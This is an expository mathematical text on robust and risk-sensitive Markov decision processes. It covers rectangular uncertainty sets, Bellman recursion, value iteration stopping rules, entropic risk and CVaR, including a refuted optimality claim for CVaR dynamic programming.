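Now suppose the decision maker has to take two bets in a row. The first pays 1 with probability p and the second pays 1 with probability 1 − p. Again p lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and it is the same for both bets. The expected total is p + (1 − p) = 1 for every p, so the worst-case expected total is also 1.

The stepwise recursion instead gives 0.4, because it takes the worst case for each bet separately. The worst case is p = 0.8 for the second bet and p = 0.2 for the first, and each bet contributes 0.2. But p cannot have both values at once. The set is not s-rectangular because a single p governs the transitions from two states.

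This can lead to a wrong decision. If 0.7 for certain were available instead of the two bets, a decision maker using backward induction would take it, although the bets guarantee an expected total of 1. The proof of Bellman's principle is still correct, but it only shows that the result is optimal according to V, which is no longer the worst-case expected total. 0.4 is still a valid lower bound, since the recursion takes the minimum over a larger set than U. Backward induction on a non-rectangular set therefore never overstates the worst-case expected total, but it may miss the best policy.

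If p could change between the bets, however, 0.4 would be the correct score. Grand-Clément proves more generally that if the adversary may choose new probabilities at every step after seeing the current state, any set has the same worst cases as the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it. The modeller therefore has to decide whether the unknown is one fixed quantity, such as a physical constant, or something that can vary over time.

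When states share an unknown, one also can't always choose the best action for each state separately. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément's notes, a decision maker starts in Left or Right and acts once. Left has an expected reward of 1 − p, where p is unknown and can be anything from 0 to 1. In Right, one can take 0 or a gamble with an expected reward of 2p − 1. Someone who starts in Right should take 0, because the gamble's expected reward could be −1.

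If a fair coin decides the starting state, taking 0 in Right guarantees an expected reward of only 0, because p may be 1 and Left then also yields 0. Taking the gamble half the time in Right gives ½(1 − p) + ¼(2p − 1) = ¼ for every p, because the gamble yields more when Left yields less. No single policy is optimal both when the starting state is Right and when it is random.

### What the decision maker and the adversary can use

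Even with an s-rectangular set, remembering the past can improve the guarantee. In the earlier example with a single state and actions a and b, if p is either 0 or 1 and stays the same over two rounds, a decision maker who ignores the past can guarantee an expected total of at most 1, by tossing a coin in both rounds. Tossing a coin in the first round, then repeating the action if it won and switching if it lost, guarantees an expected total of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, because the first round reveals p. The recursion still fails if the state records the first result, because several states would then depend on the same p and the set would no longer be s-rectangular.

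The advantage disappears if p can be any number from 0 to 1. The adversary can then choose p = 0.5, so both actions win half the time and there is nothing useful to learn. The set is now **convex**, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Grand-Clément proves that every closed, convex s-rectangular set has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. For sa-rectangular sets, this holds without convexity.

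In *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2025) study discounted problems that never end. The decision maker and the adversary may each base their choices on the whole history, on the current state and the step number, or on the current state alone, which gives nine cases for each of four kinds of problem. The stepwise recursion gives the correct score in 31 of the 36 cases.

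| Uncertainty set | Decision maker may randomise | Cases in which the recursion fails |
|---|---|---|
| sa-rectangular | yes or no | none |
| s-rectangular and convex | yes | none |
| s-rectangular, possibly not convex | yes | the decision maker uses the history or the step number, and the adversary only the current state |
| s-rectangular, convex or not | no | the same two cases, and one in which the decision maker uses the history and the adversary the current state and step number |

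Wang and colleagues trace the failures to the decision maker's ability to learn about the adversary. In every failing case, the decision maker can use more information than the adversary. When randomising is forbidden, this extra information can also substitute for it. With p fixed between 0.2 and 0.8, taking a in one round and b in the next gives an expected total of p + (1 − p) = 1, as in the two bets. The recursion allows only one unmixed action at a time and gives 0.4. A decision maker who remembers the past can instead let the choice depend on an earlier chance event, to which an adversary without a memory cannot react.

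The right assumption about the adversary depends on the application. An adversary who uses only the current state represents fixed but unknown probabilities, while one who uses the history represents hidden variables that make the probabilities seem to depend on the past. Wang and colleagues warn that too strong an adversary makes the policy overly cautious. The recursion can fail when the probabilities are fixed and the decision maker has a memory. For this case, they propose a policy that learns as it goes and becomes nearly optimal as later rewards gain weight.

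An adversary may also have to choose before seeing the current state. This makes no difference for s-rectangular sets, but for other sets the best policy may use different rules at different steps. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the best achievable score is 5/16, while policies that apply the same rule at every step score at most 3/10.

### How far rectangularity is necessary

Rectangularity is close to the weakest condition under which the recursion always works. Grand-Clément proves that, for a closed and convex uncertainty set, the robust Bellman equation gives the correct score for all reward functions, starting distributions and discount factors only if the set is s-rectangular. If the problem has at least two states and two actions, the same condition is necessary to guarantee a policy that is optimal from every starting distribution. If that policy must also be deterministic,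 the set must be sa-rectangular.

These results concern all reward functions at once, so the recursion may still be correct for a particular problem with a non-rectangular set. In the two-bet example, it would give the correct score if the second bet paid nothing. When only the rewards are uncertain, one can find an optimal policy without any such condition.

Without rectangularity, even computing the score of a given policy can be very hard. Grand-Clément presents a proof by Goh and coauthors that uses the known problem of deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. The proof turns the network into a problem in which the decision maker has no choices and receives 1 on each visit to a home point. The adversary sets the probabilities of moving along the connections and tries to delay each return home. The probabilities of moving into each point must also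 add up to 1, which links the states and, with N points, keeps the average time between returns to at most N steps. The score reaches its lowest conceivable value only if every return takes exactly N steps, which is possible only if the round trip exists.

A fast method for computing the worst-case score would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly. The puzzle is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. According to Goyal and Grand-Clement, Wiesemann and colleagues showed that finding an optimal policy for a general uncertainty set is also NP-hard. With an s-rectangular set, however, the adversary faces an ordinary sequential decision problem, in which its action in state s is to choose a member of U(s). Backward induction solves this problem too, as long as one can find the worst member of each U(s), which is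 easy for many sets defined by a maximum distance from an estimate.

Rectangular sets can be too pessimistic when common causes affect many states, because they allow the worst case in every state at once. Goyal and Grand-Clement propose r-rectangularity instead. Every transition distribution is a fixed mixture of a few underlying distributions, or factors, and the adversary chooses each factor independently. Two states that depend on the same factor therefore change together. Goyal and Grand-Clement give an efficient algorithm for such sets and prove that some optimal policy does not randomise. This does not contradict the results on necessity, because the rewards in their model depend only on the state and the action, not on the next state. In their two numerical examples, the resulting policy did better than the policy for an s-rectangular set, both under the estimated probabilities and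 in empirical tests.

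## Stochastic dynamics: guarantees for the expected total

If the decision maker knows the transition probabilities, the usual score of a policy sequence is the expected value of its total reward, or **expected total reward** for short. One could compute it by listing every course of events, but the list can double in length with each step even when only two next states are possible. The value function gives the same number without the list:

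V(πσ, s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + V(σ, s′) ], where a = π(s)

and the sum runs over s′.

The stepwise value and the expected total agree by the law of total expectation, which allows one to compute an average by grouping the cases, averaging within each group, and then averaging the results weighted by the groups' probabilities. Here each group contains the courses of events with the same next state s′. They all begin with the reward r(s, a, s′), and what follows depends only on s′ and the later policies σ. If V(σ, s′) is the expected total of the remaining steps, the average total in the group is r(s, a, s′) + V(σ, s′), and the stepwise formula weights these averages by the probabilities of the next states. Since the empty sequence has value 0, the equality holds by induction for any number of steps. Brede and Botta point out that this needs a proof, because the algorithm uses the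 stepwise value while the decision maker wants to maximise the expected total. For scores that penalise risk, the stepwise calculation can give a different result from scoring the total directly.

Bellman's principle holds by the same argument as for the minimum, since probabilities are never negative and a better value in any next state therefore cannot lower the average. The optimality equation is

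vₖ(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + vₖ₋₁(s′) ].

Any mistake that a policy sequence makes with positive probability lowers the expected total, though it may not lower the minimum. If the sequence reaches a state with probability q and its later policies are worth d less there than the best ones, correcting them raises the expected total by q × d. An optimal sequence can therefore act suboptimally only in states that it reaches with probability zero.

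### The stochastic climate example

In the stochastic version of the climate example, backward induction compares these expected totals:

| Steps left | Good, Low | Good, High | Bad, Low | Bad, High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2 | 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 + 3.2 = 6.2 | 0.8 × (4 + 3.2) + 0.2 × (0 + 1.2) = 6.0 | 0.1 × (3 + 3.2) + 0.9 × (1 + 1.2) = 2.6 | 0 + 1.2 = 1.2 |
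| 3 | 3 + 6.2 = 9.2 | 0.8 × (4 + 6.2) + 0.2 × (0 + 2.6) = 8.68 | 0.1 × (3 + 6.2) + 0.9 × (1 + 2.6) = 4.16 | 0 + 2.6 = 2.6 |

Low is always best in Bad. In Good, High is best at the last step, but Low is best at the two steps before it. High gives 0.2 more expected reward immediately but has a probability of 0.2 of tipping the world into Bad. At the last step, tipping has no further consequences. With two steps left, tipping lowers the value of the final step from 3.2 to 1.2, so the risk reduces expected later reward by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is more than the immediate gain. With three steps left, the reduction is 0.2 × (6.2 − 2.6) = 0.72.

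A decision maker who always takes the larger immediate expected reward chooses High in Good and Low in Bad. With two steps left, the expected total under this policy is 6.0 from Good and 2.6 from Bad. Over three steps from Good, it is therefore 0.8 × (4 + 6.0) + 0.2 × (0 + 2.6) = 8.52, which is 0.68 less than the optimum.

Starting from Good, the optimal sequence prescribes Low, Low and High, and the world can enter Bad only after the last action. The decision maker therefore never uses the policies for Bad. Backward induction still needs the values 1.2 and 2.6 to account for the risk of choosing High.

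### What an expected value does not promise

The optimal sequence yields 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 with probability 0.8 and 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 with probability 0.2, so the decision maker never receives exactly the expected total of 9.2. Choosing Low at all three steps yields 9 for certain. Someone who needs a total of at least 9 has good reason to prefer choosing Low throughout, although its expected total is lower.

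The score also does not measure how much the total can vary. Grand-Clément notes that, when the probabilities are known, replacing each reward that depends on the next state with its average does not change which policies are optimal. In the climate example, High in Good would then yield 3.2 whatever happened next, and the optimal sequence would yield exactly 9.2 every time. The values are also unchanged, but only the original problem exposes the decision maker to a bad total.

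A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a sequence was optimal. If the optimal sequence yields 6, the proof is still correct, because the expected total includes this outcome with probability 0.2. The sequence that always takes the larger immediate expected reward yields 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, which is more than the optimal sequence can yield. An observer who tried each sequence once would therefore be more likely than not to see the worse one yield more.

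Over many independent repetitions, the average totals approach 9.2 for the optimal sequence and 8.52 for the worse one, but after 100 repetitions of each, the worse sequence still has roughly a 5% chance of being ahead. A long record can be used to test the model but not the proof, which takes the model's probabilities as given. If the optimal sequence yielded 6 in half of 100 runs, one should doubt the assumed probability of 0.8.

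### Why remembering the past does not help

A **history-dependent** policy can use all earlier states and actions as well as the present state. If the present state and action determine the probabilities of what follows, using that history does not raise the best achievable expected total.

With one step left, an action's expected reward in state s does not depend on what happened before, so no rule can achieve an expected reward above v₁(s). With two steps left, an action leads to some state s′, from which no rule can achieve more than v₁(s′) in expectation, so no rule can achieve an expected total above v₂(s). The same argument applies at each earlier step. For example, if the world is in Good with one step left, High is worth 3.2 and Low is worth 3, whether the world has always been in Good or only just recovered. A cautious rule that chose Low after a recent recovery would lose 0.2 in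 expected reward each time it did so.

Choosing at random does not help either, because the average of several actions' values cannot exceed the largest of them.

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2023) prove in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* that, for any history-dependent policy and any starting state, there is a policy that uses only the current state and the step number and gives every state-action pair the same probability at every step. In each state at each step, the new policy chooses each action with the probability that the original policy chooses it, averaged over the histories that lead there. The two policies have the same expected total because that total is the sum of the expected rewards at each step, which depend only on the probabilities of the state-action pairs.

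A policy with a memory and its memoryless replacement have the same expected total, but they may produce particular totals with different probabilities. Suppose there is only one state and the decision maker chooses twice between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. A policy with a memory can toss a coin for the first choice and then choose the opposite, so its total is always 1. The replacement policy tosses a coin both times, so its total may be 0, 1 or 2, and its expected total is also 1. A decision maker who dislikes variation would prefer the policy with a memory, so the result does not extend to every score.

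The result also requires the state to contain everything relevant from the past and the probabilities to be known. If the probabilities are unknown, remembering past outcomes can improve the expected total, as in the repeated choice between two actions with an unknown p.

### Problems that never end

Some problems have no natural last step. If a decision maker in the climate example acts forever, the optimal choice and the shortsighted one both have an infinite expected total, so the total cannot rank them. A common remedy is to multiply a reward received t steps from now by γᵗ, where γ is a **discount factor** with 0 ≤ γ < 1.

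Blackwell already used this setting in *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962), where someone observes a system once a day, picks one of finitely many actions, and values a unit of income n days ahead at γⁿ for a discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 3 at every step is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the process ends after each step, with no further rewards. With γ = 0.9, the process then lasts 10 steps on average.

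Backward induction has no last step from which to start. On the other hand, infinitely many steps always remain, so a given state offers the same prospects whenever the decision maker enters it. It is therefore enough to look for a single value function. Define the **Bellman operator** T, which turns one value function v into another:

(Tv)(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ].

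If v gives the value of every state from the next step on, Tv gives the value of every state now. The best achievable values should be the same at both times, so they should satisfy v = Tv.

Exactly one function satisfies this equation. Suppose the values of two functions u and v differ by at most d in any state, where d is the largest such difference. For each state and action, the sums in Tu and Tv contain the same rewards, and the remaining parts differ by at most γd because the probabilities add up to 1. The largest sums therefore also differ by at most γd. Since γ < 1, T shrinks distances by a fixed factor, which makes it a **contraction**. If u and v both solve v = Tv, then d is at most γd, so d must be 0 and the two solutions are the same. A solution exists because applying T repeatedly to any starting function produces changes of at most c, γc, γ²c and so on, where c is the size of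 the first change. These changes have a finite sum, so the functions converge, and their limit is the solution v*.

In each state, let π choose an action that attains the maximum in Tv*. Using π for one step and then collecting v* is worth v*, and the same holds for any number of steps. Since γ makes whatever comes after many steps negligible, using π forever is also worth v*, so π is optimal.

No other policy has a higher expected total, even if it uses past states and actions. In Grand-Clément's proof, another policy runs for n steps and then receives a final reward equal to v* at the state it has reached. At each step the policy gets at most the maximum in Tv*, so its expected discounted total from the starting state s, including the final reward, is at most v*(s). As n grows, the discounted final reward goes to zero, so the expected total of the policy's own rewards is also at most v*(s).

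With finitely many states and actions, there is therefore a deterministic, **stationary** policy that is optimal from every starting state. A stationary policy applies the same rule at every step. If several actions attain the maximum, other policies may also be optimal, including random and history-dependent ones.

In the climate example with γ = 0.9, the optimal policy is to choose Low in both states. Starting in Good is then worth 30, and starting in Bad about 20.53. Choosing High once in Good and Low from then on is worth only about 28.5. High was best at the end of the three-step problem, but this problem has no final step. But if γ is below about 0.37, High is optimal in Good. The discount factor is part of the description of what the decision maker wants, and the proof does not establish whether it is right.

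### Value iteration and its stopping rule

**Value iteration** starts from any value function, usually 0 in every state, and applies T repeatedly. After k rounds from 0, it has solved the k-step discounted problem. It generally never reaches v* exactly, so the user needs to know when to stop and how good the resulting policy is.

Suppose a round turns v into Tv, and let δ be the largest change in any state. Let π be the policy that takes the maximising actions in that round. If value iteration carried on, the later changes would be at most γδ, γ²δ and so on, which add up to γδ/(1 − γ). So v* is within that distance of Tv. Now suppose one kept using the actions of π in every later round instead of looking for the best ones. The changes would shrink in the same way, and the values would approach those of π. The value of π is thus also within γδ/(1 − γ) of Tv, and cannot be more than

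2γδ / (1 − γ)

below the optimum in any state. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* attributes this bound to Williams and Baird. To be sure of a policy within a chosen distance ε of the optimum, one stops when δ is at most ε(1 − γ)/(2γ). The user can check this without knowing v*.

*Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (Feinberg and He, 2020) uses another rule, which often stops earlier. It stops value iteration when the largest and smallest changes in state values in a round differ by at most ε(1 − γ)/γ. This works because an equal change in all states shifts the value of every action by the same amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

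In the climate example with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, starting from 0, the rule based on the largest change stops after 61 rounds and Feinberg and He's rule after 26. Value iteration already finds the optimal policy in round 2, although its value for Good is then 5.88 instead of 30. The survey reports that this is common in practice. The extra rounds certify the policy, assuming exact arithmetic. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz have written an implementation with a machine-checked proof.

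Feinberg and He also bound the number of rounds in advance. If the largest and smallest changes in the first round differ by D, their rule needs at most

log( (1 − γ)ε / D ) / log γ

rounds, rounded up, and never less than one. In the example D is 2, so the bound is 51 rounds. With γ = 0.99 it rises to 757, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Farsighted problems are therefore more expensive to solve to a given accuracy.

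The bound applies only to nearly optimal policies. According to Feinberg and He, Feinberg and Huang showed that no polynomial in the number of state-action pairs bounds the computation value iteration needs to find an exactly optimal policy, even for a fixed discount factor. Value iteration can take many rounds to distinguish two actions that are almost equally good.

**Policy iteration** finds an exact optimum by computing the value of a whole policy, switching to any better actions, and repeating until no action changes. Starting from the shortsighted policy in the example, which is worth about 22.27 from Good, it switches to Low in Good and then stops. Each round takes more computation, because evaluating a policy exactly means solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per state.

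### Average reward

A decision maker who does not want to discount later rewards can maximise the long-run average reward per step. Without γ, however, T need not be a contraction, and the values in value iteration can grow forever. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Rates of Value Iteration for Average-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) therefore uses the best average g and a relative value h(s) for each state. If g is the same from every state, g and h satisfy g + h(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + h(s′) ]. In the climate example g = 3, h(Good) = 0 and h(Bad) = −18, so starting in Bad rather than Good lowers the total reward by 18 but does not change the long-run average. Because a finite loss does not affect this average, a policy that chooses High for the first thousand steps and Low afterwards is also optimal under this score. If recovery from Bad were impossible, g would depend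 on the starting state and a second equation would be needed. In such problems, value iteration can estimate the best average but return policies that do not achieve it. There is again a stopping rule, since *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs* (2018) proves that if the largest and smallest changes in value in a round differ by at most ε, the policy's average is within ε of the best. But in problems where an optimal policy moves through the states in a fixed cycle, the changes may never settle enough for the rule to apply.

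## When scoring step by step gives the score of the whole

Backward induction maximises V, which applies the measure anew at every step. The decision maker usually cares about a different number, which applies the measure once to all the total rewards a sequence can produce. Brede and Botta call it the **measured total reward**. For a measure M, it is

W(σ, s) = M(all total rewards that σ can produce from s),

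whereas the value function is

V(πσ, s) = M over s′ of [ r(s, a, s′) + V(σ, s′) ], where a = π(s).

V and W are equal for the two measures used so far, the minimum and the expected value. With other measures they can differ, and backward induction may then return a sequence that is provably optimal for the step-by-step score but not for the score of the whole.

### How the gap came to light

In 2017 Botta, Jansson and Ionescu published a general framework in which the user supplies both the kind of uncertainty and the measure. It included a machine-checked proof that backward induction maximises V. The proof requires only that the measure be monotone, meaning that the score must not fall if no possible result gets worse.

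At an introduction to the framework in Louvain in 2019, Marina Martínez Montero asked whether V and W are always equal. Brede and Botta found a counterexample, the non-deterministic climate problem with the plain sum of the possible results as the measure. This sum is an odd way to score an uncertain future, but it is monotone, so it met the framework's requirements.

The policy sequence prescribes High, then Low, then High, whatever the state. From Good, there are five possible courses of events:

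| States after steps 1, 2 and 3 | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Good, Good, Good | 2 + 3 + 2 | 7 |
| Good, Good, Bad | 2 + 3 + 0 | 5 |
| Bad, Good, Good | 0 + 3 + 2 | 5 |
| Bad, Good, Bad | 0 + 3 + 0 | 3 |
| Bad, Bad, Bad | 0 + 1 + 0 | 1 |

The totals add up to 21, so W = 21. The value function works backwards from the last step:

- At the last step, High is worth 2 + 0 = 2 in Good and 0 in Bad.
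- At the second step, Low is worth 3 + 2 = 5 in Good and (3 + 2) + (1 + 0) = 6 in Bad.
- At the first step, High in Good is worth (2 + 5) + (0 + 6) = 13.

So V = 13. This is less than W because W counts a reward once for every course of events that contains it, while V counts it only once. The first reward of 2 and both second-step rewards of 3 each belong to two courses, so V is lower by 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. With the minimum as the measure, V and W are both 1.

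### Three conditions on the measure

Brede and Botta prove that V and W are equal for every policy sequence and every state if the measure satisfies three conditions:

1. A certain result is worth itself: M(x) = x.
2. Results can be scored in groups: M(all results) = M(M(group 1), M(group 2), …).
3. A known reward can be added before or after scoring: M(v + x₁, …, v + xₖ) = v + M(x₁, …, xₖ), with at least one result.

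In a stochastic problem, the results have probabilities, and each group's score in condition 2 has the total probability of that group. Condition 3 requires at least one result, so every action must have at least one possible next state.

The proof goes by induction on the number of steps. With no steps left, the only total is 0, and M(0) = 0 by condition 1, which is also the value of the empty sequence. Now suppose that V and W are equal for the later policies σ. Put a policy π in front, let a = π(s), and group the possible totals by the next state s′:

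1. W(πσ, s) is the measure of all totals. By condition 2, one can score each group first and then apply M to the groups' scores.
2. Every total in the group of s′ is r(s, a, s′) plus a total that σ can produce from s′. By condition 3, the group's score is r(s, a, s′) + W(σ, s′).
3. By assumption, W(σ, s′) = V(σ, s′), so the group's score is r(s, a, s′) + V(σ, s′).
4. Applying M to these scores gives V(πσ, s), by the definition of V.

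For the expected value, this follows from the law of total expectation, as argued earlier. In deterministic problems, only one total is possible, so the conditions hold trivially.

Bellman's principle still needs monotonicity even when the three conditions hold. Monotonicity makes the policy sequence found by backward induction optimal for V, and the three conditions then make it optimal for W too. The conditions also let someone who cannot compute an optimal policy sequence compare a few candidates by V, without listing every course of events.

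### Which measures pass

All the measures in this table are monotone:

| Measure | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | yes | yes | yes |
| Minimum | yes | yes | yes |
| Maximum | yes | yes | yes |
| Sum of the results | yes | yes | no |
| Average of the results, without probabilities | yes | no | yes |
| Largest result plus 1 | no | no | yes |
| Number of results | no | no | no |

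The sum fails condition 3 because adding v to each of two results raises their sum by 2v. The sum would pass if rewards were multiplied instead of added, since v × x + v × y = v × (x + y).

Averaging is a more tempting mistake. A modeller who considers all outcomes equally likely might list them without probabilities and average them. Suppose an action leads either to a state where the total will be 1 or to a state where it will be 2 or 3. Averaging all three totals at once gives the action a score of 2. Averaging step by step gives the second state a score of 2.5, and the action a score of 1.75, the average of 1 and 2.5. A decision maker using backward induction would therefore choose a certain 1.9 over this action, even though 1.9 is less than the average of all three totals.

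The two calculations use different probabilities. The single average gives each of the three totals a probability of 1/3. The stepwise average gives each next state a probability of 1/2, so the totals 2 and 3 get 1/4 each. Stating the probabilities and using the expected value removes the ambiguity. If the next states are equally likely at each step, the expected total is 1.75, whether it is calculated step by step or directly from the totals.

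With ordinary addition, condition 1 follows from the other two. By condition 3, M(x) = x + c for some constant c. By condition 2, scoring a single result twice must give the same as scoring it once, so x + 2c = x + c and c = 0. Brede and Botta nevertheless describe the three conditions as independent, and cite the largest result plus 1 as a measure that fails only the first. That measure also fails the second, because a single result of 1 scores 2, but putting it in a group of its own and scoring twice gives 3.

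Brede and Botta leave open whether the conditions are necessary for backward induction to be correct. With the same measure, the V of a policy sequence over n steps is its largest possible total plus n, and its W is that total plus 1. V and W differ when n is more than 1, but they rank the sequences identically, so backward induction still finds the best one. A measure that fails the conditions can therefore still be usable, but it needs a separate argument.

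### The entropic risk measure

A decision maker who dislikes bad totals more than the expected value allows for can use the **entropic risk measure**

M(X) = −(1/β) log E[e^(−βX)],

where E is the expected value and β > 0 sets the aversion to risk. For β near 0 the score is close to the expected value, and for very large β it is close to the minimum. With β = log 2, the formula becomes M(X) = −log₂ E[2^(−X)], which is easy to work out by hand. At the last step of the stochastic climate example, High in Good pays 4 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The average of 2^(−X) is 0.8 × 1/16 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.25, so High scores 2. Low scores 3 and is now the better action, although High has the higher expected reward.

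The measure is monotone and satisfies all three conditions:

1. For a certain result x, the logarithm undoes the exponential and leaves x.
2. The score of a group is the number whose exponential e^(−βx) equals the group's average exponential. Averaging over groups therefore gives the average over all results.
3. Adding v to every result multiplies every exponential by e^(−βv), which raises the score by v.

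Backward induction therefore maximises the entropic score of the undiscounted total reward. For example, the sequence Low, Low, High from Good has a stepwise score of 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. Its total reward is 10 with probability 0.8 and 6 with probability 0.2, and applying the entropic score once to this distribution also gives 8.

With a discount factor γ, a present reward v and a later total X combine to v + γX, and condition 3 becomes M(v + γX) = v + γM(X). The expected value and the minimum satisfy this, but the entropic risk measure does not. For example, if γ = 0.5 and X is the reward for High above, then γM(X) = 1, but M(γX) = −log₂(0.8 × 1/4 + 0.2) = −log₂ 0.4, or about 1.32.

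The error can change the decision. Suppose the alternative to this gamble is a certain reward of 2.5 at the later step. The stepwise calculation gives the gamble a value of 2, so it ranks the certain reward higher. But when both are scored once at the start, the gamble is worth 1.32, which is more than the certain reward's 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25.

Discounting makes later stakes smaller, and this measure is less averse to small risks than to large ones. In symbols, M(γX) with aversion β equals γM(X) with aversion γβ. Using the aversion βγᵗ at step t therefore repairs the recursion. The best action in a state may then depend on how many steps have passed, even if many remain.

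### Conditional value at risk

The **conditional value at risk** (CVaR) at level α is the average of the worst outcomes that together have probability α. At α = 0.05, it is the average result in the worst 5% of cases. If including all of an outcome's probability would push the total past α, only the part needed to reach α counts. At α = 1, CVaR is the expected value, and as α approaches 0, it approaches the minimum. Banking regulators use CVaR, and researchers have applied it to problems such as automated driving and HIV treatment.

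CVaR satisfies conditions 1 and 3, even with discounting, but in general fails condition 2. Suppose two branches are equally likely. In the first, the total is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and in the second it is always 4. At level 0.5, the worst half of all cases consists of the cases with a total of 0, which have probability 0.25, and half of the cases with a total of 4. Their average is 2.

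The stepwise calculation first takes the worst half within each branch, which gives 0 and 4, and then the worst half of these two scores, which gives 0. It therefore counts only the worst half of the worst half. A decision maker offered 1 for certain would accept it using the stepwise score but reject it using the CVaR of the total.

The stepwise score can also be too high. Suppose the decision maker receives 0 with probability 1/4, and otherwise enters a branch that pays 0 with probability 1/3 and 10 with probability 2/3. The total is then 0 with probability 1/2, so its CVaR at level 0.5 is 0. The branch on its own has a CVaR of 3.33, so the stepwise score is (0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 3.33)/0.5, or about 1.67. Stepwise CVaR is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the CVaR of the total, whereas the recursion for non-rectangular uncertainty sets never overstates the guarantee.

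### A refuted claim of optimality

The worst half of all cases need not contain the worst half of each branch. It may take all of one branch and nothing of another. For a fixed policy, one can account for this by giving each branch its own risk level. If branch s has probability p(s) and y(s) is the share of it that belongs to the worst cases, then

CVaR_α(R) = min over y of (1/α) Σ p(s) y(s) CVaR_y(s)(R | s),

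where the sum runs over s, each y(s) is between 0 and 1, and Σ p(s) y(s) = α. In the example with {0, 10} and {4, 4}, the minimum is at a share of 0.5 in each branch, and the formula gives 2 × (0.5 × 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 4) = 2, as it should.

In 2015 Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone turned this formula into a dynamic programme for finding the best policy. They added the current risk level to the state and chose the best action for each combination of the two. Because risk levels lie between 0 and 1, a computer can cover them with a grid. Chow and colleagues claimed that this procedure finds the optimal policy, and several later methods built on it, including one for planning the motion of automated vehicles.

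*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the claim is false, no matter how fine the grid is. In the paper's counterexample, the decision maker starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 pays 10. In state 1, the decision maker can take 0 for certain or a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. The level is 0.5.

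If the decision maker takes the certain 0, the worst half of all cases is the half that starts in state 1, so the CVaR is 0. With the gamble, the worst half consists of the −50, with probability 0.2, and part of the 10, with probability 0.3, so the CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. Choosing between the two at random does not help, so the best achievable score is 0, but the dynamic programme returns 4.

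It gets this number by letting the action in state 1 depend on that state's risk level. The certain 0 is better at levels below 0.6, and the gamble is better above that, because the worst cases then include enough of the 100s. The minimum over shares is therefore at 0.6 in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2. State 1 contributes nothing, and state 2 contributes 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 4. But someone who has chosen the certain 0 cannot switch to the gamble when the worst half of cases lies entirely in state 1.

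The true problem is to choose a policy first and then find its worst cases, which is a maximum over policies of a minimum over shares. The dynamic programme reverses the order and lets the policy respond to the shares, which can raise the result but never lower it. Hau and colleagues suspect that the error went unnoticed because the formula is correct for evaluating a fixed policy and fails only when used to choose one.

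The error can also lead to a bad decision. In a second example by Hau and colleagues, again at level 0.5, the dynamic programme computes a score of 100 and selects an action whose true CVaR is 0, while another action has a CVaR of 50. Changing the rewards can make this loss arbitrarily large.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the error to inconsistent risk levels. In the second example, the dynamic programme assigns the level 0.5 to the state where the choice is made, and picks an action that has a fixed payoff. With this action, the worst half of all cases lies entirely in that state, so the correct level there is 1. But at level 1 the computed policy prescribes a different action, so no assignment of risk levels fits both the policy and its true worst cases. Godbout and Durand prove that the method never values a policy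 below its true CVaR, and overvalues it exactly when no consistent assignment exists. A search for the highest value can therefore favour a policy because its value is inflated, and the reported value can make the policy look safer than it is.

A policy that ignores the risk level does not have this problem. But the method was appealing partly because a single policy, with the risk level as an input, would be optimal for every initial level. Godbout and Durand show that this is impossible in general. In the second example, the best policies for the initial levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with the same current risk level of 0.5, and each needs a different action there. A better algorithm could not fix this, because the state and current risk level do not contain enough information to determine the right action. It is still an open question whether the method can be repaired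 for a single initial level.

The order of optimisation also explains why a related method works for **value at risk**, the highest threshold that the total falls below with probability at most α. Hau and colleagues show that one can write this score as a maximum over risk levels instead of a minimum. Choosing the policy is also a maximisation, and two maximisations give the same result in either order.

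### Adding the running total to the state

One can optimise CVaR correctly by rewriting it as an expected value. For any random total R,

CVaR_α(R) = max over z of [ z − (1/α) E[max(z − R, 0)] ].

The number z acts as a target, and max(z − R, 0) is the shortfall below it. In the example with {0, 10} and {4, 4}, the best target is 4. Only the total of 0 falls below this target. The shortfall is 4 and has probability 0.25, so the formula gives 4 − 2 × 0.25 × 4 = 2.

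For a fixed z, the decision maker only has to minimise the expected shortfall, which backward induction can do if the state also records the rewards received so far. All rewards before the end become 0, and the final reward is minus the shortfall. The decision maker then picks the z with the highest score. The maximums over policies and over z can be taken in either order. In the counterexample with the gamble, any target from 0 to 10 is optimal, and the method correctly returns the certain 0 with a score of 0.

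Recording the running total while still applying CVaR at every step would not help. In the example with {0, 10} and {4, 4}, all rewards come at the end, so the running total adds no information before then and the stepwise score remains 0. The repair works because the measure applied at each step is now the expected value, which satisfies the three conditions.

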